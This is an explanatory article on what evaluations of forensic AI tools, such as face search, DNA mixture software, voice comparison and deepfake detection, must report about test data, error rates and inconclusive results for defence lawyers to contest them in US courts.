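# What an evaluation of a forensic AI tool must report for defence lawyers to use it

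## Forensic AI tools and how a defence lawyer contests them

A forensic AI tool is software that uses statistics or machine learning to analyse, compare or interpret evidence in a criminal case. Police use these tools to search for faces, crime laboratories use them to interpret DNA that several people have left on one object, and cities buy systems that detect gunshots in street noise. Some have been in use for well over a decade. One DNA program, STRmix, has been used in more than 220,000 cases worldwide, according to a developer's count cited in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022). A survey cited in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) found that by 2016 at least a quarter of the 15,000 state and local police agencies in the United States had access to face recognition.

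In the adversarial system of the United States, police and prosecutors look for evidence of guilt, and the defence looks for flaws in that evidence. Abebe and colleagues point out that nobody else in the system has a duty to look for those flaws. So whether anyone notices a tool's mistake in a particular case depends heavily on what the defence lawyer can learn about the tool.

### What goes in and what comes out

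A face search starts from a probe photo, often a still from a surveillance camera. An officer picks a database of faces with known identities, sometimes edits the photo, and runs the search. The software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. The officer then compares the faces by eye and decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe photo, so both the software and the officer can make mistakes. Many departments treat a candidate as an investigative lead, not as grounds for arrest. As of 2025, no court had admitted a face search result as identification evidence at trial, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter of the US federal judges' manual on scientific evidence.

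Probabilistic genotyping software analyses DNA mixtures. A DNA profile appears as a row of peaks on a chart, each marking an allele, one of the variants that people can carry at a given point in their DNA. In a mixture, every contributor's peaks appear on the same chart. *DNA Mixtures*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the result to alphabet soup. A bowl may hold every letter in JOHN Q SUSPECT although the only contributors were PATRICK QUEEN and JUSTIN OHR. Mixtures with tiny amounts of DNA are even harder to interpret, because real peaks can vanish and noise can look like a peak.

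The analyst gives the software the mixture, the defendant's profile, an estimate of how many people contributed, and two hypotheses to compare. Many of these programs then simulate possible combinations of contributors and evaluate how likely each one is to have produced the observed profile, as the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, explains to judges. The output is a likelihood ratio:

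LR = P(mixture | the defendant and two unknown people contributed) / P(mixture | three unknown people contributed)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the mixture is a thousand times more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second. A ratio below 1 favours the second. The odds that the defendant contributed also depend on everything else in the case, so the ratio alone does not give them. Suppose that, before the DNA result, the defendant was no more likely to have contributed than any of 100,000 other people. A ratio of 1,000 would then raise the odds from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, which is far from proof.

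A New York murder case shows how easily a likelihood ratio can be misread. Two leading programs analysed the same DNA from under a dead boy's fingernail. TrueAllele's report gave no statistical support for a match with the accused, Oral Hillary, while STRmix produced a likelihood ratio of 300,000 against him. The National Academies' guide treats that figure as a comparison between people, in which Hillary is 300,000 times likelier to be a contributor than somebody picked at random. But a likelihood ratio compares how probable the DNA mixture is if he contributed with how probable it is if he did not. It doesn't give the probability that he contributed. These programs also cannot determine how or when the DNA arrived. NIST gives the example of someone whose DNA ends up on a doorknob they never touched, because they shook hands with a person who then touched it.

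The other tools have simpler outputs. A gunshot detection system takes in sound from microphones and issues an alert with a place and a time. Voice comparison software takes two recordings and returns a score for how strongly they point to the same speaker. A deepfake detector takes an image, video or recording and returns a score for how likely it is that AI generated or altered it. US prosecutors still rarely use speaker recognition as evidence, although investigators have used it on false marine distress calls.

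### Counting the errors

Somebody must choose a threshold, the score above which the tool reports a match or an alert. To find out how often the tool is right at that threshold, researchers run a validation study, in which they test it on samples whose true answer, the ground truth, they know independently of the tool. In a hypothetical study of voice comparison software, they might record 100 pairs of clips from the same speaker and 100 pairs from different speakers, then run the software on every pair.

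| Ground truth | Tool reports a match | Tool reports no match |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker (100 pairs) | 90 (correct) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Different speakers (100 pairs) | 5 (false positives) | 95 (correct) |

A false positive is a reported link that does not exist, and a false negative is a real link that the tool misses. Each rate has its own denominator. The false positive rate is 5 out of the 100 different-speaker pairs, or 5%, and the false negative rate is 10 out of the 100 same-speaker pairs, or 10%. The tool's overall accuracy is 92.5% (185 correct out of 200), but a lawyer could not work out either error rate from that figure alone. Raising the threshold would normally reduce false positives and increase false negatives, so the error rates are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

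For DNA software, a likelihood ratio above 1 for someone who did not contribute to the sample is a false positive. This is usually the error an innocent defendant has to fear, but that depends on what the prosecution wants to prove. If prosecutors rely on a deepfake detector to show that an incriminating recording is genuine, the dangerous error is a false negative, in which the detector fails to flag a fake.

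### Plea, hearing and trial

Most US convictions come from guilty pleas, so plea negotiation is often the only chance to contest a tool. It matters most for face search, because no judge will hold a hearing on a result that police treat as a lead and prosecutors never offer in evidence. Abebe and colleagues argue that the constitutional right to effective counsel may oblige the defence to test forensic evidence this early. They advise lawyers to demand information at once through discovery (the procedure for obtaining what the prosecution holds), the *Brady* rule, which obliges prosecutors to hand over evidence that helps the defence, and subpoenas to the developer. The lawyer needs to know whether police or a laboratory used a tool, which version they used, what they put into it and what came out. Any other information about the tool has to come from a published evaluation, since there is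 seldom time to commission a new one. Jin and Salehi cite a national study in which almost three quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanours or 150 felonies per lawyer per year. In New Orleans, some defenders once had about seven minutes per client.

At an admissibility hearing, the two sides argue before a judge about whether the jury may hear the evidence. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony, and judges apply it using *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. *Daubert* gives judges five factors to weigh, none of them decisive: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has gone through peer review and publication, its "known or potential error rate", whether standards control its operation, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

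The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded polygraph evidence because the method lacked "general acceptance" in its scientific field. The legal scholar Andrea Roth notes in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that a minority of states keep that test. Some states use both *Frye* and *Daubert*. In Alabama, a *Daubert*-style rule covers most scientific testimony, but *Frye* most likely still applies when an adult is charged with less than a felony, according to NCJI's *State-by-State Compendium Standards of Evidence* (2023).

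The lawyer should bring different material depending on which test the court applies. Under *Frye*, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a judge could more or less count how many scientists accepted a method, so published disagreement about a tool is useful. Under *Daubert*, the judge has to examine the method itself, so the lawyer can argue that the tool's error rate is missing or irrelevant. Since a 2023 amendment, Rule 702 has explicitly required the side offering the evidence to show that the method is more likely than not reliable, and reliably applied in the case. But a judge need not make that finding unless the other side objects, and an objection that cites nothing specific about the tool is unlikely to succeed.

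If the judge admits the evidence, the lawyer can still challenge it before the jury. The traditional method is cross-examination, which Roth argues works badly on machines. A programmer can describe the software in broad terms, but the algorithm produced the result in the case, and questioning the programmer won't reveal more about the context of that result. Roth concludes that the tool has to be scrutinised through testing before it reaches a courtroom. At trial, the lawyer therefore needs test results that an expert witness can explain to lay people, showing how often the tool errs on evidence like that in the case and who measured the error rate.

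Finding a defect is not enough by itself. A software expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine, found 19,500 errors and believed nine of them could affect a reading. The court admitted the reading, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that those errors had caused a false result in the case.

### Valid in principle, valid in this case

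The Alcotest ruling depended on the difference between the reliability of a tool in general and the reliability of one result from it. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), calls these foundational validity and validity as applied. A method has foundational validity, meaning it can work in principle, if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. Validity as applied means that the people in a particular case used the method reliably. PCAST matched the first to Rule 702's requirement of reliable principles and methods, and the second to its requirement that the expert has applied them reliably to the facts.

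A method can be valid in general and still give an unreliable result in a particular case. The National Academies give the example of a qualified fingerprint examiner who applies a well-tested method to a print too smudged to be like any in the studies. Software creates more opportunities for this, because people make choices that affect its results. For example, an officer may edit the probe photo, or an analyst may estimate how many people contributed to a DNA mixture. In the case against Hillary, who was later acquitted, the judge excluded the STRmix result despite the program's record elsewhere. The laboratory had not internally validated STRmix, meaning it had not shown that the program worked with its own equipment and procedures.

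PCAST also said that the expert should report the method's false positive rate and its sensitivity (the share of true links it finds), and should show that the samples in the underlying studies are relevant to the facts of the case. A defence lawyer can ask almost any witness who relies on a tool whether they have done this.

The National District Attorneys Association objected that some forensic methods rest on experience and need no validation studies, and the Justice Department called PCAST's criteria for a proper study too narrow. PCAST replied that none of its critics had named another way to establish that such a method is valid. Even if experience were enough for an examiner comparing handwriting, the first objection hardly applies to software, which has no professional experience and which anyone with access can run on samples with known answers. The objection to narrow criteria is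 harder to dismiss, since people can reasonably disagree about how many studies are enough and how closely they must resemble casework.

An average accuracy figure can hide the kinds of cases in which a tool fails. Abebe and colleagues imagine a DNA program that is right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the remaining 1%. A validation study would correctly report 99% accuracy, but the risk of error in any one case would be either zero or 100%. If the 1% are, say, the mixtures with five contributors, a defendant whose case involves such a mixture learns nothing from the 99% figure, and a jury that hears it will be badly misled. Real tools do not fail so cleanly, but a similar pattern is plausible. For example, a gunshot detector may do well on quiet streets and poorly amid fireworks, traffic or construction.

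No study can test a tool on the defendant's own sample, because every piece of evidence is unique and nobody knows the true answer for that sample. Abebe and colleagues accept that validation describes groups of samples and never guarantees the result for a single one. They propose robust adversarial testing, in which the defence chooses groups that resemble the case, but they concede that groups drawn too narrowly would rule out all statistical software. Somebody therefore has to decide which features of the evidence count. For DNA mixtures, a NIST-led review they cite details more than twenty factors that affect how well the software performs, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and the share that each person left.

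## Test data that resemble the evidence in the case

Test data are representative of a case when they resemble the evidence in every feature that affects how often the tool errs, closely enough that the tool's results on them are a fair guide to how it performed in the case. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) explains what this means for software that compares voices and returns a likelihood ratio. Its thirteen authors, most of them forensic scientists, agreed on how to decide from test results whether a system is good enough for court. Most of their answer applies to other forensic AI tools too.

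### What has to match

The most obvious feature to match is the quality of the sample. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after a face search on a surveillance photo, and that many such searches use low-resolution images with the face partly hidden. Community Resource Hub's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* describes police submitting filtered social media photos, scans from photo albums and artists' sketches. A test that uses only passport-style portraits does not measure a tool's accuracy on any of these images.

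A sample's complexity depends on what else it contains. A DNA mixture may have two contributors or five, and a manipulated video may show one fake face among several real ones.

Mobile networks, compression, echoing rooms and distance from the microphone all alter a recorded voice. Morrison and colleagues also list stress, illness, deliberate disguise, talking over noise and the years that may pass between two recordings of the same person. The two recordings being compared, such as a threatening voicemail and a police interview, were usually made under different conditions. Morrison and colleagues therefore recommend that in every test pair one recording should match the conditions of the questioned recording and the other should match those of the known one. Klug, Jessen and colleagues, in *Collection and analysis of multi-condition audio recordings for forensic automatic speaker recognition*,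 cite an experiment by Kelly and Hansen in which software compared whispered speech with normal speech. Its equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal) was about 20%, compared with at most 7.4% when both recordings were whispered.

In voice comparison, the test data should also come from the relevant population, which is the group the unknown speaker would belong to if he or she were not the defendant. If the caller was plainly a woman with an Australian accent, a test on American men is irrelevant. Klug and colleagues, who include scientists at the German federal police, report that the force had validated its software only on telephone calls by men speaking German, although Arabic, Turkish and Russian were also common in its casework.

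### Look-alikes

Drawing two people at random is the easiest way to make non-matching pairs for a test, but those pairs are unsuitable for a case that began with a database search. The search picks out people whose data closely resemble the evidence, and two people drawn at random are usually less alike.

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) quotes a false positive rate of 0.0001% from a NIST test of face recognition on high-quality images, or one false match per million comparisons of two different people. Suppose an officer uses software with this error rate to search a database of ten million faces for a man who is not in it. The software makes ten million comparisons, so it returns ten innocent people on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it returns nobody is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in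 22,000.

Suppose a researcher runs the same software on 1,000 random pairs of different people. There is a 99.9% chance that it makes no mistakes. That result is correct but nearly useless to a defendant found by the search, because he is one of the few people in ten million whose faces score closest to the culprit's. If another tool or an officer then checks the match, the error rate of that check on random pairs does not apply to him either, because his face already resembles the culprit's.

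Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, tested how accuracy changes when the wrong candidates look more or less like the person being sought. Each test worked like a police lineup, with a probe photo, one other photo of the same person, and five decoys. The software was right if it scored the true match above every decoy, so guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. The researchers generated 8,000 synthetic identities and chose the decoys by the software's own similarity scores. With the five closest look-alikes, a well-known network called FaceNet was right 75.5% of the time. As they replaced only the decoys with less similar faces, its accuracy rose to 94.9%.

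FaceNet is old and newer systems do better, so the gap of about 20 points is more useful than either figure. The gap probably understates the problem in one way, because a search of millions of faces will find closer look-alikes than a search of 8,000. The lineup also always contained the right person, so the test doesn't cover the situation most dangerous to an innocent suspect, when the culprit isn't in the database.

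Voice tests have the same weakness. Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022), in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, paired each of 108 women with every other, which gave 11,556 different-speaker pairs. They point out that their very low likelihood ratios may come from pairs of women who sound quite different, and nobody would send such a pair to a laboratory. For DNA, the nearest equivalent of a look-alike is a close relative of the true contributor, and Abebe and colleagues mention relatives among the factors that affect DNA software.

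An evaluation can easily test what happens when the right person is not in the database. The tester removes that person before each search and counts how often the tool returns somebody else above the threshold. The test database has to be about as big as the one the police use, because a smaller one would lack many of the look-alikes.

### A worked model from voice comparison

The best-documented example of testing under the conditions of a case is forensic_eval_01, which ran from 2016 to 2019. *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) summarises the outcome. The organisers based the test on the conditions of one real case. The questioned recording was a 46-second landline call with people talking in the background, saved with lossy compression. The known recording was a 126-second interview in an echoing room with ventilation noise.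 The test set contained recordings in those conditions from 61 men who spoke Australian English, giving 111 same-speaker pairs and 6,720 different-speaker pairs. A further 105 speakers made up a separate training set.

The organisers published the rules first, and anyone who wanted the data had to agree to submit a paper. That made it harder to run the test quietly and publish only a good result. Practitioners and researchers tested ten systems, most of them commercial. The organisers scored each one with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

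Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

The formula penalises a likelihood ratio that supports the wrong conclusion, and the penalty grows with the strength of that support. If two recordings come from the same speaker, the penalty is 0.014 for a ratio of 100, 1 for a ratio of 1, and 6.7 for a ratio of 1/100. Lower scores are better, and a system that always gave a ratio of 1, which provides no information, would score 1.

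The scores ran from 0.593 for the worst system to 0.208 for the best, and the equal error rates from 13.9% to 2.2%. Systems based on newer technology mostly did better. Systems that their users had adjusted with data from the conditions of the case also did better than systems trained only on other data, and more such data helped more. So a vendor's figure for the software as supplied may overstate or understate how well it performs as a laboratory has set it up. Morrison and Enzinger add that all these results come from the conditions of a single case, and that even the ranking of the systems might change in another.

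Weber and colleagues' software equalled the best score on forensic_eval_01, 0.208. When a new case involved recordings different from those in forensic_eval_01, they built a new test set in the way that Morrison and colleagues recommend.

The team began by describing the evidence. The questioned and known recordings were all calls from mobile phones to call centres, and the speaker was a woman with an Australian accent. They asked the suppliers of the recordings how the files had been stored, and learned that the questioned recordings came in three formats, two of which differed from the format of the known recordings. They also measured background noise and counted the seconds of usable speech in each call.

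The published tests cover all three formats and ten lengths of questioned speech, from 5 to 180 seconds, for a total of 30 conditions. In the case itself, the testers matched the exact lengths.

To test on recordings whose speakers were known, the researchers used a research database in which 233 women had each attended at least two sessions, usually about a week or more apart. They processed these clean, studio-style recordings with software that imitated the mobile network, then the landline, then each call centre's storage format. They used each woman's first session as the questioned recording and her later sessions as the known one.

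They then split the women at random, with 125 for training and 108 for testing. The last stage of the software, which turns raw scores into likelihood ratios, also needs training, and the team retrained it for each comparison on data that excluded the speakers being compared. Before using the women's recordings, they ran the whole procedure on men's recordings in case they needed to change the system. Changing it after seeing the final test results would have made those results misleadingly good.

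| Usable speech in the questioned recording | Cllr for women, across the three formats |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.374 to 0.456 |
| 10 seconds | 0.238 to 0.349 |
| 30 seconds | 0.122 to 0.150 |
| 90 seconds | 0.081 to 0.095 |

The length of the recording mattered far more than the format. For men with 45 seconds of speech, Cllr was between 0.057 and 0.118, compared with 0.208 on the benchmark, which has a similar population and recording length. Weber and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmark's poorer recordings. Relying on the benchmark figure would have understated the tool's performance here, and would have overstated it in a case with recordings worse than the benchmark's.

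The error can be serious. In *Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach*, Enzinger and Morrison (2017) tested a method from a 2012 Australian trial under conditions similar to those of the case, and it performed very poorly.

Morrison and colleagues say that whether test data are close enough to the case is a subjective judgement, and that the expert should tell the court so. The expert should also explain its basis and describe the data clearly, so that a second expert or the judge can dispute that judgement. Where possible, the description should include measurements of the mismatch, such as differences in noise, bandwidth, compression or length of speech. If the expert has no suitable test data and cannot get any, Morrison and colleagues recommend not running the software on the evidence.

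The test data also limit what the tool can credibly report. Morrison and colleagues give the example of a test that produced likelihood ratios between 1/1,000 and 100, followed by a ratio of 10,000 in the case. A ratio that far outside the range probably means that the test data, or the data used for the last stage of the software, do not resemble the evidence. In the Weber tests, five seconds of speech would support a ratio in the hundreds but not one far beyond that. A defence lawyer can compare the ratio in the case with the test range without access to the software.

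### Faces that look like police images

Researchers testing face recognition have mostly taken good images and degraded them in controlled ways. Cuellar and colleagues generated 50,000 synthetic faces and used another program to label them by race and gender. For each run they drew a gallery of 167 faces and 167 probes, 83 of which had a counterpart in the gallery. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose and resolution, one at a time, and ran ArcFace, a widely used open-source recognition model, at the threshold its developers recommend. They repeated the whole procedure 256 times.

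The false negative rate rose as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. The false positive rate generally fell. It was highest near the original image quality, although low contrast and excessive brightness also produced many false positives. Its peak was about a twentieth of the peak false negative rate. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that a degraded face scores low against everybody, so fewer wrong people score above the threshold. Error rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women. As quality fell, these gaps narrowed for false positives and widened for false negatives.

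This result depends on a fixed threshold, so it does not show that bad images rarely produce false matches. If a police system instead returns the top 20 candidates whatever their scores, a blurred probe still produces 20 names, and a false negative then means that the culprit is not among them and everyone on the list is innocent. The evaluation and the case file both need to state which of the two systems the police used.

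Cuellar and colleagues also conclude that face recognition remains substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions and for the worst-affected groups. Their design cannot support that conclusion for real searches, because a gallery of 167 random faces contains hardly any look-alikes. They also changed only one factor at a time, whereas a real surveillance still is often dark, blurred and taken from above. They leave the combined effects to future work.

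When Norman and colleagues combined a turned head, dark glasses or a mask, and low light in the probe image, FaceNet's accuracy in the lineup fell to 63.1% and ArcFace's fell from 95.6% to 88.4%. ArcFace scored 95.6% on clean synthetic faces but 82.7% on photographs of real people from the web, so a test on clean synthetic faces alone would have shown about 4 errors in 100 instead of about 17. They could close the gap by adjusting how much blur, noise and compression they added to the synthetic faces until the results matched those on real faces, but that requires a set of real faces for comparison.

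### Deepfakes from the wild

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests deepfake detectors on material that had actually circulated. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists and fact-checkers used. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A team of seven labelled it by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for physical signs of manipulation.

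A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Open-source detectors that had scored close to 1 on academic data lost nearly half of that on real-world material. One audio detector, AASIST, fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than chance. The best video detector fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

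Commercial products did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 of them, and the best in each category reached an accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Each category had six or eight products, so a typical product probably did worse. When the best image detector called an image fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes, which is the dangerous error for a defendant who says that a photo is fabricated.

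Some of the failures came from features that academic data sets lack. Adding background music is a common trick, and it raised the audio detectors' false negative rate by about 26 points, even after Chandra and colleagues had retrained them on part of the new data. Text laid over images lowered the retrained image detectors' accuracy by 9 points.

All the commercial versions date from December 2024 or earlier, and both fakes and detectors have changed since, but later tests gave similar results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists several, including one where images that had fooled people brought leading detectors' performance closer to chance. In another, a benchmark from the identity-checking company Sumsub, most open-source detectors failed after simple changes to image quality. Audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes found a similar gap between laboratory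 and real-world performance.

### What the evaluation must state about its data

A lawyer can only compare the test data with the evidence if the evaluation describes them in some detail.

| What to state | Example | What the lawyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Chandra and colleagues: media that users flagged as suspect in 2024 | Ask whether the evidence comes from a similar place and period |
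| Size | Weber and colleagues: 108 women, which made 11,556 non-matching pairs | Count people as well as pairs, since the same 108 voices recur throughout |
| Selection | Norman and colleagues: the five most similar faces as decoys | Ask whether the wrong candidates were look-alikes or random |
| Exclusions | Klug and colleagues: no clipped recordings and no emotional or drunken speech | Check whether the evidence is of a kind that the test left out |
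| Range of each feature | Weber and colleagues: 5 to 180 seconds of speech | Check whether the evidence falls inside the range |
| Overlap with training data | Weber and colleagues: 125 other women for training | Discount the result if the same people appear in both |

Exclusions from the test data deserve more attention than they usually get. Klug and colleagues first used loose criteria for including German recordings, and the software performed quite poorly. They then removed the recordings that were causing the poor results. That is defensible if the laboratory would also refuse to run the software on such recordings in a real case, and for 15 years only 10–20% of the voice cases at the German federal police met the requirements for using it. If a laboratory tests on the filtered set but accepts whatever recordings the police send, its error rates don't measure how the software performs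 in its casework.

Some exclusions are easy to miss. Chandra and colleagues left out every item that their labellers could not classify as real or fake, and these may well have been the hardest ones. When a detector failed to process a file, they dropped the file from that detector's score. Both choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but they could overstate how well a detector would perform on a disputed recording.

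Overlap between the test and training data makes results look better than they should, because the software may have learned the particular test items instead of the general task. Using different files is not enough to prevent this. Software trained on a speaker's voice has an advantage with new recordings of that speaker, and it will not have that advantage in a case. Morrison and colleagues therefore require different speakers, or a procedure that leaves each speaker out of training in turn. The same reasoning applies to faces, and probably to gunshot recordings from the same microphones on the same streets.

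Even a careful study can leave it unclear whether the training and test data overlap. Norman and colleagues took their real faces from the public collection CASIA-WebFace, which they also name among the training sets for both networks they tested. If the versions they used had trained on that collection, the 82.7% for real faces is itself too high. An evaluation could settle this in one sentence by naming the training data and confirming that no person appears in both the training and test sets.

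Overlap is subtler when developers train on one part of a collection and test on the rest. Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of their data and tested them on the remaining 40%, where the average AUC for audio rose by about 80%. Both parts come from the same year and the same websites. The improvement shows that representative training data help, but not how well a detector will do on fakes made with next year's software.

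### Objections

One objection to testing on real evidence is that ground truth is rarely available. Klug and colleagues built a test set from real case recordings and accept that some uncertainty about who was speaking remained. They wanted 20 speakers for each condition but found only seven for the comparison of voice messages with telephone calls. One of the seven scored so oddly that they reported the results with and without him.

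When Chandra and colleagues could not trace an audio clip to a source, they labelled it "fake" only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They warn that this ties the labels to existing detectors, which probably helps explain why commercial tools did so well on audio. The same problem would arise if a laboratory treated past convictions as the correct answers when testing a tool, since the tool may have helped obtain them.

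Evaluators usually make mock samples from people whose identity is certain and degrade them in controlled ways, as Weber and colleagues did. This works, but Klug and colleagues argue that it gives optimistic results, because in real evidence several problems occur together in unpredictable mixtures. An evaluation therefore needs both mock and real samples. A large set of mock samples gives enough comparisons to measure an error rate, and a small set of real ones shows whether that rate is believable. Evaluators who have only mock samples should say so and should not describe them as casework.

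Privacy is the second obstacle, because real evidence contains victims' voices and strangers' faces. *Voicing concerns* (2021), a review of data protection in speech research, found that the legal status of forensic speech recordings was unclear. But a laboratory can describe its recordings to the defence without releasing them, for example by publishing that its questioned calls last between 8 and 70 seconds. Where an expert does need the data, there are workable compromises. Klug and colleagues cut names, addresses and telephone numbers out of their recordings, and the forensic_eval_01 data are available on request. Chandra and colleagues share their data only with people who work on deepfake detection or at research institutions, which might shut out some defence experts.

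The hardest objection to answer is that no test set can cover every case. The number of possible combinations of conditions grows quickly, and building even one test set takes effort. The organisers of forensic_eval_01 kept entries open for about two years, and many contributors still struggled to find the time. A police force that runs thousands of face searches will not build a new test for each one.

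Morrison and colleagues allow a laboratory to test in advance under the conditions it expects, and to reuse the results when a case is close enough. If a case falls between tested conditions, the expert may interpolate and explain how. An expert could interpolate Weber's results for a 25-second recording, because they include figures for 20 and 30 seconds. Extrapolating to two seconds would be unreliable, because the tests included no recordings shorter than five seconds and error was already rising steeply as recordings got shorter.

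Some practitioners think this is too restrictive. In *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, Kirchhübel and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that there is only one acceptable way to validate a voice comparison method. They defend competency tests for experts who compare voices by ear and by acoustic measurement. That may be a fair point about human experts, because the expert is part of the method, and Morrison and colleagues limited their recommendations to systems that produce numerical likelihood ratios. But the argument does not help someone who wants to rely on software, which can be tested on thousands of pairs with little extra effort.

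An evaluation should also say plainly which conditions nobody has tested. Klug and colleagues do this for the German federal police, reporting that most languages and recording types had not been tested, especially combinations in which the two recordings differ. Such a statement is easy for the laboratory to write. If a case involves an untested condition, the prosecution has to explain why the result should count anyway.

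## How errors are defined, counted and bounded

Evaluators make several choices when they turn the outputs of a validation study into an error rate, so two honest evaluators can report very different rates from the same outputs. These choices depend on whether the tool returns a decision, a list of candidates or a likelihood ratio.

### Match or no match

The false positive rate is calculated from different-source pairs only, and the false negative rate from same-source pairs only, so the mix of pairs in the test affects neither rate. It does affect precision, the share of reported matches that are correct. In the hypothetical voice test described earlier, the software made 90 correct matches and 5 false ones, so its precision was 90 out of 95, or about 95%. If the tester had used 10,000 different-speaker pairs instead of 100, the software would have made about 500 false matches, and its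 precision would have been about 15%, with both error rates unchanged. A lawyer can therefore learn little from a claim that 95% of a tool's matches are correct without knowing how many pairs of each kind the testers used.

Many methods also allow a third answer, "inconclusive". The dispute over how to count it began with human examiners of fingerprints and bullets. Researchers test these examiners in black-box studies, giving them items of known source and recording only their answers. Luby and Kadane note in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) that the two studies they examined counted every inconclusive as correct, while other researchers would leave inconclusives out.

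The choice makes a large difference in a 2014 study by the Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which 218 firearms examiners compared cartridge cases. In 2,178 comparisons of cases fired by different guns, they made 22 false identifications and 1,421 correct eliminations, and answered "inconclusive" 735 times.

| Treatment of the 735 inconclusives | Calculation | False positive rate |
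|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST left inconclusive results out of its error rates, reasoning that the evidence used against a defendant normally comes from a conclusive examination. Counting them as correct lets examiners lower their error rate by declining the hard comparisons, although an examiner who declines to answer has not said anything false. Counting them all as errors is too strict, because some evidence cannot support an answer and a guess would be worse.

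The Ames examiners answered "inconclusive" on about 34% of comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, but on only 11 of 1,090 comparisons (1%) of cases from the same gun. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, which revisits several firearms studies, found this imbalance in some regions, and large differences between regions with different norms for training and reporting. (AFTE is the firearms examiners' professional association.) The imbalance matters to innocent suspects because a comparison that could have cleared their gun may be called inconclusive instead.

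Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, treat an inconclusive as appropriate or inappropriate under the method's own rules, not as correct or incorrect. They use "performance" for a separate matter, how well the method distinguishes same-source from different-source comparisons. Luby and Kadane instead divide the variation in inconclusive answers into components. If nearly everyone finds a pair inconclusive, the pair is probably hard, but if one examiner declines pairs that others answer correctly, the problem is probably the examiner.

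The dispute over how to count inconclusive answers is easier to settle for software, because those answers come from a fixed rule that anyone with access can run again. A laboratory might treat any likelihood ratio between 1/100 and 100 as inconclusive, or the software might fail to process a file. An evaluation should report how many answers of each kind there were for same-source and for different-source samples. The lawyer can then calculate the error rate with inconclusive answers left out, counted as correct, or counted as errors, and ask the prosecution's expert why the laboratory chose the rate it quotes.

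### Searches

A search can fail in more ways than a comparison, because it may return nobody, the wrong person or a long list. Evaluators call a search "mated" if the person in the probe photo is in the database and "non-mated" if not. The two standard rates depend on N, the number of people or images in the database (the gallery), R, the number of candidates examined, and T, the threshold:

FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return anyone scoring above T / all non-mated searches

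FNIR(N, R, T) = mated searches that do not return the right person among the top R candidates with a score above T / all mated searches

FPIR is the false positive identification rate, and FNIR is the false negative identification rate. Some evaluations report the true positive identification rate, which is 1 minus FNIR. One example is *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute.

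NIST has measured these rates for years in a programme now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. It is still running, and the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced results from the latest round in August. In *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) describes the tests as black-box, free to developers and run on images that NIST does not release. NIST does not train, adjust or certify the algorithms.

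In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), testers enrolled police mugshots of 12 million people, then ran 154,549 searches for people who were enrolled and 331,254 for people who were not. They scored the results in two ways to match the two ways police and other agencies use the software.

In investigation mode, the threshold T is 0 and the software returns a fixed number of candidates, whatever their scores. A search for somebody who is not in the gallery (a non-mated search) still returns a full list, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% by definition. The testers measure only misses, which they report for the top candidate alone (rank 1) and for lists of up to 50. In identification mode, they raise T until only a chosen share of non-mated searches return anyone, then report how many mated searches fail at that threshold. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition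 takes top score* gives the chosen FPIR in the ranking it covers as 0.003, or three non-mated searches in a thousand.

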